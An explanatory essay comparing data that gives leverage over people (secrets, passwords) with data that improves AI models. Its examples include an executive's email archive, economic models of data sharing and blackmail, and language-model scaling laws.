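# Data that gives leverage over people and data that makes AI more capable

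## The two kinds of data and what counts as strategic advantage

Data gives power to governments, companies and criminals in two ways. Leverage data is about a particular person or organization, such as a password, a medical diagnosis, or the lowest price a company will accept in a negotiation. Whoever holds it can pressure, deceive, predict or break into that target. Capability data is valuable because an AI model performs better on many tasks after training on it. Web pages, textbooks and computer code are the usual examples, and it hardly matters who wrote them.

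The difference between the two kinds of data matters when judging how much a stolen database or a very large collection of text would help a state or company compete with others. Both are called "data", but a claim that holds for passwords may not hold for a trillion words of web text.

### One archive, two uses

Suppose that somebody gets hold of a company executive's complete email archive, 200,000 messages. (That is a lot of email. The best-known real collection of this sort comes from the energy company Enron, and its 2015 release has 517,401 messages from 150 inboxes.)

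Nearly all of the archive is useless for gaining leverage. Its holder goes through lunch arrangements and forwarded newsletters hoping to find one useful message, such as one in which the executive admits hiding a loss from the auditors. That message may give the holder leverage over the executive, unless the loss is already public or the executive would rather confess than be blackmailed.

The same file has very little value as training material because of how training works. A language model handles text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program runs real text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*,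 where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that learning to predict the next token produces general ability because almost any task with text can be written as a passage to continue. For example, correctly continuing an English sentence followed by the words "translated to French is" requires translating the sentence.

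The FineWeb corpus contains 15 trillion tokens of web text. At about 300 tokens per email, the executive's archive comes to 60 million tokens, or 0.0004% of FineWeb's size.

The archive's share of the training data stays tiny even if these estimates are corrected. The figure of 300 tokens a message is an assumption, and probably a low one. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an earlier public training corpus, included the Enron emails, and its figures work out at roughly 500 tokens a message. That would raise the archive to about 100 million tokens and its share to 0.0007%. Cleaning would lower the share. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran the Enron emails through filters like those that AI developers use on web text, which removed four in five messages, most of them as duplicates. FineWeb is also no longer especially large. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token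 Context Intelligence* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese model family DeepSeek-V4, gives a training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, of which the archive would make up about 0.0002%.

A text's share of training tokens only roughly measures its value, since models learn more from some text than from other text. Penedo and colleagues selected the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier rated as highly educational, and models trained on that small part did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. An executive's emails might likewise be better than the average web page for some purposes, such as learning how companies negotiate. But they would have to be many thousands of times better for one archive to make a visible difference to a general model.

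A developer also wants something different from emails than a blackmailer does. Gao and colleagues say they included the Enron messages in their corpus to help models with email as a form of writing, which their other sources hardly contained. What individual employees had confided to each other didn't matter for this purpose. DeepSeek, which developed DeepSeek-V4, describes the purpose of its public web data in similarly general terms, as building a "broad understanding of world knowledge".

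A model can also work on the archive without being trained on it. The holder puts emails into the model's context, the text it reads while doing a task, and asks whether any of them mentions a concealed loss. This context data doesn't change the model's weights. DeepSeek-V4 accepts one million tokens of context, so reading the whole archive would take sixty passes. Alternatively, a search program could first pick out the relevant messages, a method called retrieval. Neither method is expensive. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists prices between $0.14 and $5 per million input tokens for leading models at the time of DeepSeek-V4's release. Reading all 200,000 emails once would therefore cost between about $8 and $300, plus a little for the answers.

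Ryan and colleagues compared training a model on facts with placing the facts in its context. They used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and up to 20,000 facts from the Enron emails, each written as a question and answer. In one version, a search program found the hundred most relevant facts and placed them in the model's context. In another, the researchers trained the facts into an adapter, a set of extra weights attached to the model. They then asked for the same facts in different words. With 20,000 facts, the model answered 93% of the questions correctly using the search program and 75% using the best adapter.

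That comparison makes search look better than it should, because search only had to find a reworded copy of the question. The adapters also all came from a single training recipe, which failed altogether at some adapter sizes, so training can probably achieve more than 75%. Ryan and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the program had to find the right messages among 103,638 emails. The best model, GPT-4o, still answered 81% of the questions correctly. Models scored below 5% without the emails, but that is partly because the researchers kept a question only if two models failed to answer it unaided.

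Even so, someone looking for a secret in an email archive has little reason to train a model on the emails. Having a model read them takes little compute and gives more exact answers, and the model can be one that a stranger trained on other people's text.

Whether a file is "leverage data" or "capability data" depends on how it is used, and the same file can be used both ways at once. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released the Enron emails in 2003 during an investigation of western energy markets, in which the emails mattered for what they revealed about a particular company. Years later, Gao and colleagues trained language models on the same messages as samples of English. Some valuable data has neither use. If an attachment in the executive's archive contains the formula for a new coating, a rival can copy the coating, but the formula gives no leverage over the inventor and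 makes no model noticeably better.

### The anonymity test

One simple way to tell whether data is valuable for leverage or for training AI is to check whether it stays useful without the names. If every person, company, address and account number in an archive is replaced with a meaningless placeholder, a model can still learn from the text how people phrase a refusal or explain a delay to a client. But a blackmailer can't use the fact that an unidentified person hid a loss from auditors, or a password without the account it belongs to.

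Jones and Tonetti make the first half of this point in slides for a talk on their model of the data economy from *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020): "Data can be useful even if anonymous." Their standard example is data as an input to machine learning, such as in medical detection or self-driving cars. They deliberately leave out data that helps a firm make a better-informed decision about a price or a purchase, and most leverage data is closer to that kind.

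FineWeb offers some practical support. Its makers masked email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) before release, and models trained on it still did better than models trained on other open web corpora. This support is weak because the masking was so light. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a model trained partly on text from the FineWeb family, warns that names and phone numbers may remain in the training data. A proper experiment would compare two models trained on the same text, one with the names left in and one with placeholders instead.

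The Enron experiments suggest that names help make data useful for gaining leverage over people. A conventional keyword search found the right email among its top five results for 87.5% of the questions, and Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the names of people and events that appeared in both the questions and the emails. Without those names, a searcher would lose the main way of finding relevant emails and would not know whom to threaten.

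The test sorts data by degree, and some cases are hard to classify. Removing names does not always hide people. For example, very few people could have sent a message about next week's merger of the country's two largest airlines. Some capability also depends on names, since a model that never saw any could not identify the author of *Middlemarch*. A model might also learn from nameless emails how a chief executive writes when asking the finance department for an urgent payment. Those emails are capability data under this test, even if a fraudster later benefits from them.

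### Sharing, exclusion and decay

Three terms from economics and physics describe how the value of data changes as it spreads and ages. Data is non-rival, meaning many parties can use it at once without using it up. It is excludable to the extent that its holder can keep others from using it. Jones and Tonetti consider data "highly excludable" because its owner can encrypt it and monitor who has access. Its half-life is the time it takes to lose half its value by some stated measure, such as the share of stolen passwords that still work or the accuracy of a model trained on old text.

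The measure matters because the executive's archive would have a different half-life for each use. A password in the emails is useless once the executive changes it, but the same emails are still good samples of business English.

In computer science, the similar phrase "data leverage" has another meaning. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the power that comes from technology's dependence on data that people generate. Members of the public use it against a technology company when they withhold or delete their data (a "data strike"), feed the company misleading data, or give their data to a competitor. In a 2026 restatement, *Back to the basics of data leverage*, Vincent concedes that each contributor matters less as training sets grow, just as the executive's archive makes little difference among 15 trillion tokens. He sees more promise in scarce data that only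 a few experts can supply, including the data that companies use to evaluate their models. This bargaining power of data suppliers plays no part in what follows, where "leverage data" means data that gives power over the people it describes.

### Three sizes of advantage

The value of a dataset also depends on what its holder is trying to win. The executive's secret gives an advantage over one target, and its value is limited to what that target can deliver, such as a contract or a login to the company's network, so it depends heavily on the target's position. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without any superhuman intelligence. Leverage over that one person would have consequences for everyone.

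An advantage over competitors is a lead over others who are trying to do the same thing, whether companies selling software or states building weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of the race between states to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), says that "Advantage is necessarily relative." FineWeb, for example, is excellent capability data, but anyone may download it, so it puts nobody ahead of a rival who has downloaded it too. Penedo and colleagues report that AI developers often treat how they select and clean their training data as a closely guarded trade secret, as one would expect if their lead depends on rivals not knowing these methods.

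Most arguments about an AI takeover concern the largest size of advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Sotala adds a lower threshold, which he calls a major strategic advantage. It is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, with ten million deaths or more. Blackmailing the official with the nuclear arsenal might reach that lower threshold, but it would not make the blackmailer ruler of the world.

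Because domination is hard to recognize in advance, Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more practical definition. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing its own development. Pimpale adds that the actor might plausibly be willing to do this, a condition that Bostrom had kept separate. A plague that spared only a chosen few might therefore count as a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would never release it.

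Both definitions are very hard to meet. Pimpale and *The Manhattan Trap* agree that the leader would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by destroying a rival's missiles before the rival could launch them. The nearest historical case Pimpale finds is the early Cold War, when only the United States had usable atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some American hawks wanted to strike during that period, but their government never did, and the Soviet Union built its own weapons with the help of information from its spies.

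A lead over competitors can be real without being decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on whether states should hurry to build human-level AI, suggests that very advanced AI might well let its owner dominate rivals who still had today's systems, but not rivals who were only slightly behind. To be decisive, capability data would then have to create a large lead and maintain it, which depends on whether rivals hold the same data or can find a substitute.

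## Economic theory: what happens to the value when others hold the same data

Economists can value data as an input to production, like labor or machinery, or as knowledge that someone uses to make a decision. An input to production stays useful when others have a copy, but knowledge about an opponent or a market may become worthless.

### Data as an input to production

Jones and Tonetti treat data as an input to production and distinguish it from ideas. They define an idea as a set of instructions for making something, such as the software that steers a self-driving car. Recordings of how expert drivers steered and braked are data, which cannot drive a car alone but which a developer can use to produce the software.

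In their model, a firm's output is

Y = D^η × L

where *L* is the firm's labor, *D* is the data it uses, and η (the Greek letter eta) measures how much data matters. Doubling the labor doubles the output, since the additional workers can use the same data as everyone else. Doubling both labor and data more than doubles the output. With η = 0.06, the value that Jones and Tonetti use in their main example, output rises to about 2.085 times what it was. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and here it comes from non-rivalry. A firm with twice as many workers needs twice as many desks and forklifts, but it doesn't need a second copy of its data.

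The same reasoning applies to a whole industry. In the model, each unit a firm sells produces one unit of data, as when every mile that customers drive produces a recording. If *N* firms of equal size share their data, the data available to each is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Here *x* is the share of its own data that a firm uses, *x̃* is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. Without sharing, *x̃* is zero and Tesla learns only from its own customers. With sharing, Tesla also learns from Waymo's and Uber's customers, and the amount of data it can learn from grows with the number of firms. Jones and Tonetti compare this to a world in which every auto worker could use the entire industry's machinery at once.

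The value of η is largely a guess. Jones and Tonetti started from their own "casual guess" that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP and chose η to match. They also looked at image recognition systems, whose error rates fell by 5% to 6% on average with each doubling of the training images. But they did not calculate η from this, because nobody knows how much more productive a firm becomes when its software makes fewer errors. At η = 0.06, doubling a firm's data without adding labor raises its output by about 4%.

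### Why firms hoard data anyway

If data can serve every firm at once, it seems wasteful for only one firm to use it. Firms in the model could sell copies of their data and keep using the original. They sell few, because a competitor who knows more about a firm's product is more likely to replace it (economists call this creative destruction).

Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm's yearly chance of being replaced rises with the square of the share of its data that it sells. A firm that sells all its data faces a 20% chance each year, so it can expect to last five years. In the numerical example in their 2019 working paper, firms sell 13% of their data, although selling 56% would be best for society. A firm can expect to keep its market for roughly 300 years if it sells 13%, and about 16 years if it sells 56%. (Their March 2020 slides give the two shares as 16% and 66%.) Jones and Tonetti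 make clear that none of these figures is an estimate for a real economy, but the published version of the paper also finds that firms hoard data.

If a firm shares its data and a competitor takes over its product, the loss falls on the firm and not on society, because customers still get the product and the data is as useful as before. The firm protects its data to preserve the data's exclusivity value, the part of its worth that disappears when others hold it too. In the example, this protection leaves people consuming about 10% less than they would under the best arrangement. A law banning all data sales would cut consumption by about half.

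The Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research center, published a critique of how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. It traces rivalry to the economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who asked whether one person's use of a good subtracts from or prevents another's. According to the critique, Jones and Tonetti actually model specificity, meaning how much less an asset is worth outside the company that owns it. They assume that other firms can readily use one firm's data, but often they can't. When two researchers at New York University asked engineers and executives how they would build a competitor to Facebook from exported Facebook data, the answers were discouraging. The researchers compared the task to rebuilding an office building from its furniture. During a bankruptcy at the casino company Caesars, assessors valued its customer loyalty program at nearly $1 billion,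 but according to an official report, the program would probably be hard to sell because another company would struggle to merge it with its own.

This criticism weakens the case for large gains from sharing, but it doesn't show that data is rival. If a competitor copied Caesars' customer records and couldn't use them, Caesars would still have its records. The critique is wrong that the model breaks down mathematically if firms can't learn from each other's data. When the term for other firms' data is zero, the formula above still includes each firm's own data, and Jones and Tonetti use this case to calculate what happens when a law bans data sales. They acknowledge that their model treats every firm's data as equally useful, and suggest that it fits a single industry better than a whole economy.

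Data that gives leverage over a person is specific to that person, but it hardly matters who holds it. A competitor, a criminal and a foreign intelligence service could all threaten an executive with the same compromising email.

More seriously for leverage data, the model leaves out data used to make better-informed decisions. In the working paper, Jones and Tonetti give as examples a firm that learns how sensitive a customer is to prices and an insurer that refuses people with high health risks. The holder of such data learns something about the other party to a deal, and the holder's gain may be the other party's loss.

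Jones and Tonetti point to an alternative view from the economists Farboodi and Veldkamp, who treat data as a way to reduce forecasting errors. This suggests that the returns to data are bounded, since no forecast can be better than perfect. The value of many secrets is bounded in the same way. For example, once a buyer knows the lowest price a seller will accept, ten more emails confirming it are worth nothing.

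### What information is worth to a decision-maker

Decision theory has a standard formula for the value of information. It is the expected payoff of someone who learns a fact before choosing, minus the expected payoff of the same person choosing without it:

V = E[max over *a* of u(*a*, *z*)] − max over *a* of E[u(*a*, *z*)]

Here *a* is the action, *z* is the unknown fact, u is the payoff, and E means the average over all possible values of *z*. The two halves differ only in whether the person sees *z* before choosing an action. A person with the information can pick the best action for the actual *z*, while a person without it has to pick a single action that does well on average.

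Suppose a machine is worth 110 to a buyer, who can make the seller one offer. The seller's lowest acceptable price is either 60 or 80, with equal probability. An uninformed buyer does best by offering 80, which the seller always accepts, for a profit of 30. Offering 60 would bring a profit of 50 half the time, or 25 on average. A buyer who has learned the seller's lowest price from the seller's emails offers exactly that price and makes either 50 or 30, for an average of 40, so the emails are worth 10 to the buyer.

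Those 10 come entirely from the seller. The sale happens either way, but a seller who would have accepted 60 now gets 60 instead of 80. The formula also does not account for who else has the information. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that the information's value can depend entirely on this.

Hirshleifer imagines a community of identical people. Each has 100 units of corn this year and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. Everyone believes that a good harvest has a probability of 60%. People can trade two kinds of claim: one pays a unit of corn next year only if the harvest is good, and the other pays a unit only if it is bad. Under these assumptions, a good-harvest claim costs 0.3 units of present corn and a bad-harvest claim costs 0.5.

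Now suppose one person learns that the harvest will be good. Nobody else knows yet that bad-harvest claims are worthless, so this person can sell 80 of them for 40 units of corn and use the corn to buy 133 more good-harvest claims. Someone who learned that the harvest would be bad would sell good-harvest claims to buy bad-harvest ones, and would have 200 units of corn instead of 80. Averaged over both possibilities, expected utility rises from 9.537 to 10.210. Under Hirshleifer's assumptions, that increase is worth as much as nearly doubling next year's corn.

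The informed person can do still better by betting everything on the good harvest and then telling everyone it is coming. The price of good-harvest claims jumps to 0.5, and the person sells some of them at a profit. This raises expected utility to 10.883, which is as good as nearly doubling the corn in both years.

If everyone learns about the harvest before trading, expected utility is 9.537, the same as when nobody knew about it. Nobody will buy a claim that everyone knows is worthless, so everyone keeps the corn they started with. As Hirshleifer puts it, "Information is of value only if it can affect action." The forecast has no value to the community, so all of its large value to one person was exclusivity value.

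This result depends on people only trading corn, not investing it. Hirshleifer also considers a case where each person can invest one unit of present corn in preparing for either a good harvest or a bad one. Preparing for a good harvest yields 25 units if the harvest is good, and preparing for a bad one yields 24 if it is bad. At the original prices, preparing for a bad harvest is more profitable, because 24 bad-harvest claims sell for 12 and 25 good-harvest claims for only 7.5. Someone who secretly knows that the harvest will be good therefore still prepares for a bad one, and sells the bad-harvest claims to somebody else before they prove worthless. If the forecast is public, everyone prepares for the good harvest and the community has more corn.

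Information can help people produce more, and this benefit remains when everybody has it. It can also let one person profit at others' expense, but only while the others don't have it. Even when a forecast can guide investment, Hirshleifer finds that a private forecast is worth far more to an individual than a public one, so people may spend too much on finding things out before others do.

Economists still disagree about how to respond to this. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe proposals for financial markets that range from subsidizing the acquisition of information to taxing trades based on it, and they consider the welfare effects of such policies largely unexplored.

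News of the loss that the executive in the email archive hid from the auditors has both kinds of value. An investor who learns of it early can sell shares to people who haven't heard. Once the loss is public, no one can do that, but investors in general can stop putting money into a failing company.

Hirshleifer's speculator profits when prices change and so wants publicity after placing a bet, while a blackmailer has to prevent it. Both have trouble selling what they know to a third party, because anyone could claim to have a valuable secret, and a seller who reveals it as proof has nothing left to sell.

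### A simple model of a threat

The legal economist Shavell defines blackmail as a threat to expose information unless the target gives up money or something else of value. The following model uses invented numbers, only to illustrate how much a target would pay and how that amount changes when others know the secret.

Suppose exposure of a secret would cost the target *h*. The holder demands a payment *d*, and exposes the secret with probability *q* if the target refuses and *r* if the target pays. Somebody else exposes it with probability *s*, whatever the target does.

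If the target refuses, the secret comes out with probability s + (1 − s)q. Either somebody else exposes it or, failing that, the holder does. If the target pays, the probability is s + (1 − s)r, and the payment is gone as well. The target compares the two expected losses:

- Refusing costs [s + (1 − s)q]h.
- Paying costs d + [s + (1 − s)r]h.

Paying is cheaper only if

d < (1 − s)(q − r)h

The difference q − r is how much the payment reduces the risk that this holder talks. The factor 1 − s is the probability that nobody else talks, and if somebody else does, the payment is wasted.

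In this example, the target loses 100 if the secret is exposed. The holder exposes it 80% of the time if the target refuses to pay and 10% of the time if the target pays. If nobody else knows the secret, the target gives in to any demand below 70. The table shows what happens when others also hold the secret and each independently has a 20% chance of exposing it.

| Other holders | Chance that at least one of them exposes the secret | Largest demand the target would meet |
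|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 |
| 1 | 20% | 56 |
| 3 | 49% | 36 |
| 5 | 67% | 23 |
| 10 | 89% | 7.5 |

When five others hold the same secret, it is still as damaging as before, but a holder can get only about a third as much for keeping it quiet.

Assuming that the holders act independently exaggerates this decline in some cases. If the five other holders belong to one criminal gang, they will probably all expose the secret or all keep it. If there is a 20% chance that the gang exposes it, the limit is 56, the same as with one other holder.

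A holder who carries out the threat loses the leverage. In the model, exposure makes *s* equal to 1 and the limit zero, since nobody pays to hide what everyone knows. Exposure might still benefit someone with several targets. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of what makes extortion work, notes that the outcome of a threat can also send a signal to others. A blackmailer with secrets about twenty executives might expose one to frighten the other nineteen. But a blackmailer with only one secret about one executive would give up the only thing that executive was willing to pay for.

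This creates a problem for the blackmailer before any exposure. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. He suggests that the threatener can make an irrevocable commitment, stake something of value that is lost if the threat is a bluff, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. In the model, all four raise the target's estimate of *q*.

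Besides a high *q*, the holder needs the target to believe that *r* is low. The holder still has the email after taking the money and can expose it anyway or demand more. Deleting a copy in front of the target doesn't prove the email is gone, since there may be other copies. A target who expects further demands will pay less now, because they count those future payments as part of the price.

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyzes threats by someone who can't commit either to carrying out the threat after a refusal or to holding back after a payment. If exposure would cost the threatener something, the threat fails because the target knows the threatener won't carry it out. In the terms of the simple model, *q* is zero. If the threatener would benefit from exposure, the target can't rely on them to hold back after being paid. Shavell and Spier find that, when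 the game has a fixed last round, this threatener carries out the threat and the target pays nothing.

In the last round, a threatener who gains from exposure has no further payments to wait for and will expose the secret even if the target has just paid. The target therefore refuses to pay in that round. The threatener then has nothing to wait for in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Here *q* and *r* are both 1, and the limit is again zero.

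A threat is more likely to work if the relationship has no known end. A target who pays a little every month gives the holder a reason to stay silent, because exposure would end the payments. This works as long as the holder expects the future payments to be worth more than whatever exposure would bring. The leverage then provides a modest income rather than one large payment, and that income stops if anyone else reveals the secret.

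### Rivalry, exclusion and allies

Leverage data and capability data are both nonrival. Copying a secret does not use it up, so six people can read the executive's email and the sixth learns exactly as much as the first. A secret still loses value as more people hold it, because it is no longer exclusive. That loss of exclusivity value explains the fall from 70 to 23 in the example.

By the Ostroms' test, some uses of leverage data subtract from what others can do with it. Exposing a secret ends the leverage of everyone who holds it. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may alert the company, which then changes the password and locks out every other thief. Merely holding the data, or reading it to predict what the target will do, leaves others able to use it as before.

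Blackmailers compete for the target's money or cooperation, which is limited. An executive who can award only one contract can't give it to two blackmailers. Suppose that six blackmailers hold the secret from the earlier example, and each independently exposes it 80% of the time if refused and 10% of the time if paid. If the choice is between paying all six and paying none, the target would pay at most 53 in total, or about 9 each, compared with 70 for a single blackmailer.

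Information loses much less value when allies share it, because they have little reason to expose it or make competing demands. If one intelligence agency tells five allied agencies about an official's secret, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the limit only falls from 70 to about 67. The agencies may gain far more than this from sharing if one of them is in a better position to approach the official. Even less value is lost when the information doesn't support a threat. If an army tells an ally where an enemy radar station is, both can use the location in their plans. The enemy may move the radar if it finds out, so much depends on whether the allies can keep a secret.

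Capability data gives no lead over competitors who have it too, as with the freely available FineWeb. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if two firms have the same amount of labor, the ratio of their outputs is (D₁/D₂)^η. With η = 0.06, a firm with ten times as much data as its competitor produces about 15% more. If the competitor copies the data, the lead disappears, although the first firm produces as much as it did before. (The 15% depends on a guess about the whole economy, so it says little about how much better an AI model would become with ten times the data.)

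Hirshleifer's example of Eli Whitney shows the same thing happening to an invention. Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop others from copying it. The copies helped cotton production expand enormously. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could also have profited by betting on the price of cotton or buying land suited to growing it before others realized what his machine would do. He could have profited this way only while he knew more than everyone else, but the gin stayed useful to anyone who had one.

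An advantage over competitors therefore requires keeping the data from them, whether it is leverage data or capability data. How easy this is depends partly on the data's size. Jones and Tonetti contrast large datasets, which a company can lock away, with ideas, which people carry to new jobs. By that reasoning, a secret is harder to contain than a training corpus, because anyone who has read the executive's email can repeat its contents, while no employee can memorize 15 trillion tokens.

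A training corpus has a different weakness, which is that competitors may be able to use other data instead. Jones and Tonetti mention that Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, while Waymo built artificial towns and drove its own test cars there. Even if Tesla kept its recordings secret, Waymo would still have driving data. By contrast, a blackmailer who lacks the executive's email can't use an email from someone else, unless that person can deliver the same contract.

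For both kinds of data, then, a holder usually does best by sharing with partners and excluding competitors. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms would like to merge into a single company, because its divisions could all use the same data without fearing that one would replace another. Their example is hospitals, which could diagnose patients more accurately if they merged and trained their software on all of their patients' records. Companies or states that pool their data without merging get some of the same benefit, but each partner then holds a copy that it could later use against the others.

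## Training experiments: how much capability more data buys

Jones and Tonetti had to guess how much a firm gains from more data. Researchers have measured this gain for language models by training many models on different amounts of text and comparing how well each one predicts the next token.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The models had up to 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) and trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. One formula described the results:

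L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, the average of −log *p* that training lowers. It has three parts:

- *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. It stays above zero because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, where *N* is the number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, where *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on.

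Researchers fit the other numbers to the results. Each doubling of the text shrinks the last term by the same fraction, so each doubling helps less than the one before.

The numbers that Hoffmann and colleagues first published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. The published formula fitted these runs badly, and its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 runs. One of the original researchers later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

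L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The correction supports the original paper's main advice that a developer with more computing power should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The corrected formula puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind's other methods did, while the faulty one put it at about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the advice again and also found it robust.

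The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.930 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 14.5%. The limited amount of training text accounts for only 0.032 of the loss. The table shows how much the predicted loss would fall if the developer changed one thing.

| Change | Fall in loss, corrected formula | Fall in loss, original formula |
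|---|---|---|
| Add the executive's email archive (60 million tokens) | 0.00000005 | 0.00000008 |
| Double the corpus | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Make the corpus ten times as large | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Double the number of parameters | 0.017 | 0.018 |

The archive lowers the loss by about one part in 40 million. Doubling the corpus would lower it by roughly 150,000 times as much, but would still only raise the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 14.5% to 14.6%.

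Small differences in loss can matter, though. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. By the corrected formula, their losses differ by only 0.026, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. By that comparison, doubling FineWeb would bring a modest but real improvement. An unlimited supply of similar text would remove the whole 0.032, slightly more than the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

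These predictions go far beyond the data used to fit the formula, since FineWeb is thirty times larger than the largest corpus in the original experiments. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that choices about how to train and test models and fit formulas to the results can lead to quite different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula that usually predicts large training runs better. In one test, its error on the furthest extrapolations was about a sixth of the older formula's, but in another the two errors were nearly equal. The value of doubling a corpus is therefore uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two or more, but the archive's contribution would be too small to detect even if the formula were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

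### Data for a single domain

The formula counts every token the same, whether it comes from a physics textbook or a page of advertisements. That is reasonable for predicting average loss over ordinary web text, but predictions about a particular skill can be badly wrong.

Mathematics and code, for example, make up only about 0.3% of one large web corpus, according to *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025). If a developer enlarged a corpus of FineWeb's size by 0.3%, the formula predicts that the loss would fall by 0.00004 or less. But if all the new text were mathematics and code, the model would train on twice as much of it. Developers of leading models routinely use this by training first on general web text and then on code and mathematics.

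*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) accounts for differences between tokens. It compares several ways of selecting text from the same web corpus and fits a separate scaling law for each test of ability. It reports that models do better when the selected text resembles the task.

Private data could then give its owner a large lead in one field. Medicine is a good test of this, because hospitals hold records that are not on the web. Results so far mostly favor general models. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical questions, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best specialized medical model. *LiveMedBench* still recommends specialization for small models, because MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, nearly matched Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.9% against 6.4%). That recommendation is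 hard to accept, because the general model Qwen3-14B is about half the size of MedGemma and scored 15.4% on the same test.

Comparing a model before and after specialized training gives better evidence for specialization. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) trained existing models further on German medical text. A model with 7 billion parameters then won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a general model with 24 billion as it had before. It may still have lost most of them, and the extra training made the models wordier and more likely to mix languages. The medical text came from a successor to FineWeb that anyone can download, so the gain is from selecting data rather than owning it.

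Private hospital records have helped too. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes GatorTron, a model trained on tens of billions of words of clinical text from a single health system. It also cites research in which specialized clinical models still beat much larger models on many tasks involving patient records.

None of these comparisons separates the value of private data from the effect of a model's size. A cleaner experiment would train the same leading model twice, once with a hospital's records and once without. Hospitals can also take the cheaper option of giving the strongest general model a patient's records as context data. A specialized model gives its owner a lead only if it outperforms a general model used this way.

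### What developers do about the shortage of text

Developers may have enough computing power to train larger models but not enough text to train them on. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The estimate leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times.

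*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pre-training quadruples each year. Hoffmann and colleagues advise developers with four times the computing power to double both the size of the model and the amount of text. If a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, the size of DeepSeek-V4's, doubled every year, it would pass 300 trillion in a little over three years.

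The easiest response is to reuse the same text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) studied this. According to a summary of the results in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text. After that, the gains shrink quickly. A model trained on the same passages too often starts to memorize them instead of learning patterns that hold for other text, a problem called overfitting.

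Newer research gets more out of a fixed amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited its models to 200 million tokens of training text. With standard settings, models overfitted if they were too large or saw the text too often. The researchers then tuned weight decay for each model size, and larger models kept improving. Weight decay pulls a model's weights toward zero during training so that it can't fit every peculiarity of the text.

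*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses small training runs to predict the right settings for larger ones, and combines this with ensembling, which means training several models and merging their predictions. On 100 million tokens from FineWeb, about the size of the executive's archive, the method lowered the loss by more than 0.15 compared with earlier methods for limited data. That is far more than any change in the table above, but a model trained on so little text starts with much more loss to remove. It is not yet known whether the method helps as much with trillions of tokens.

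All of these methods replace data with computing power. They reduce the disadvantage of a developer who has plenty of chips but lacks a competitor's private text.

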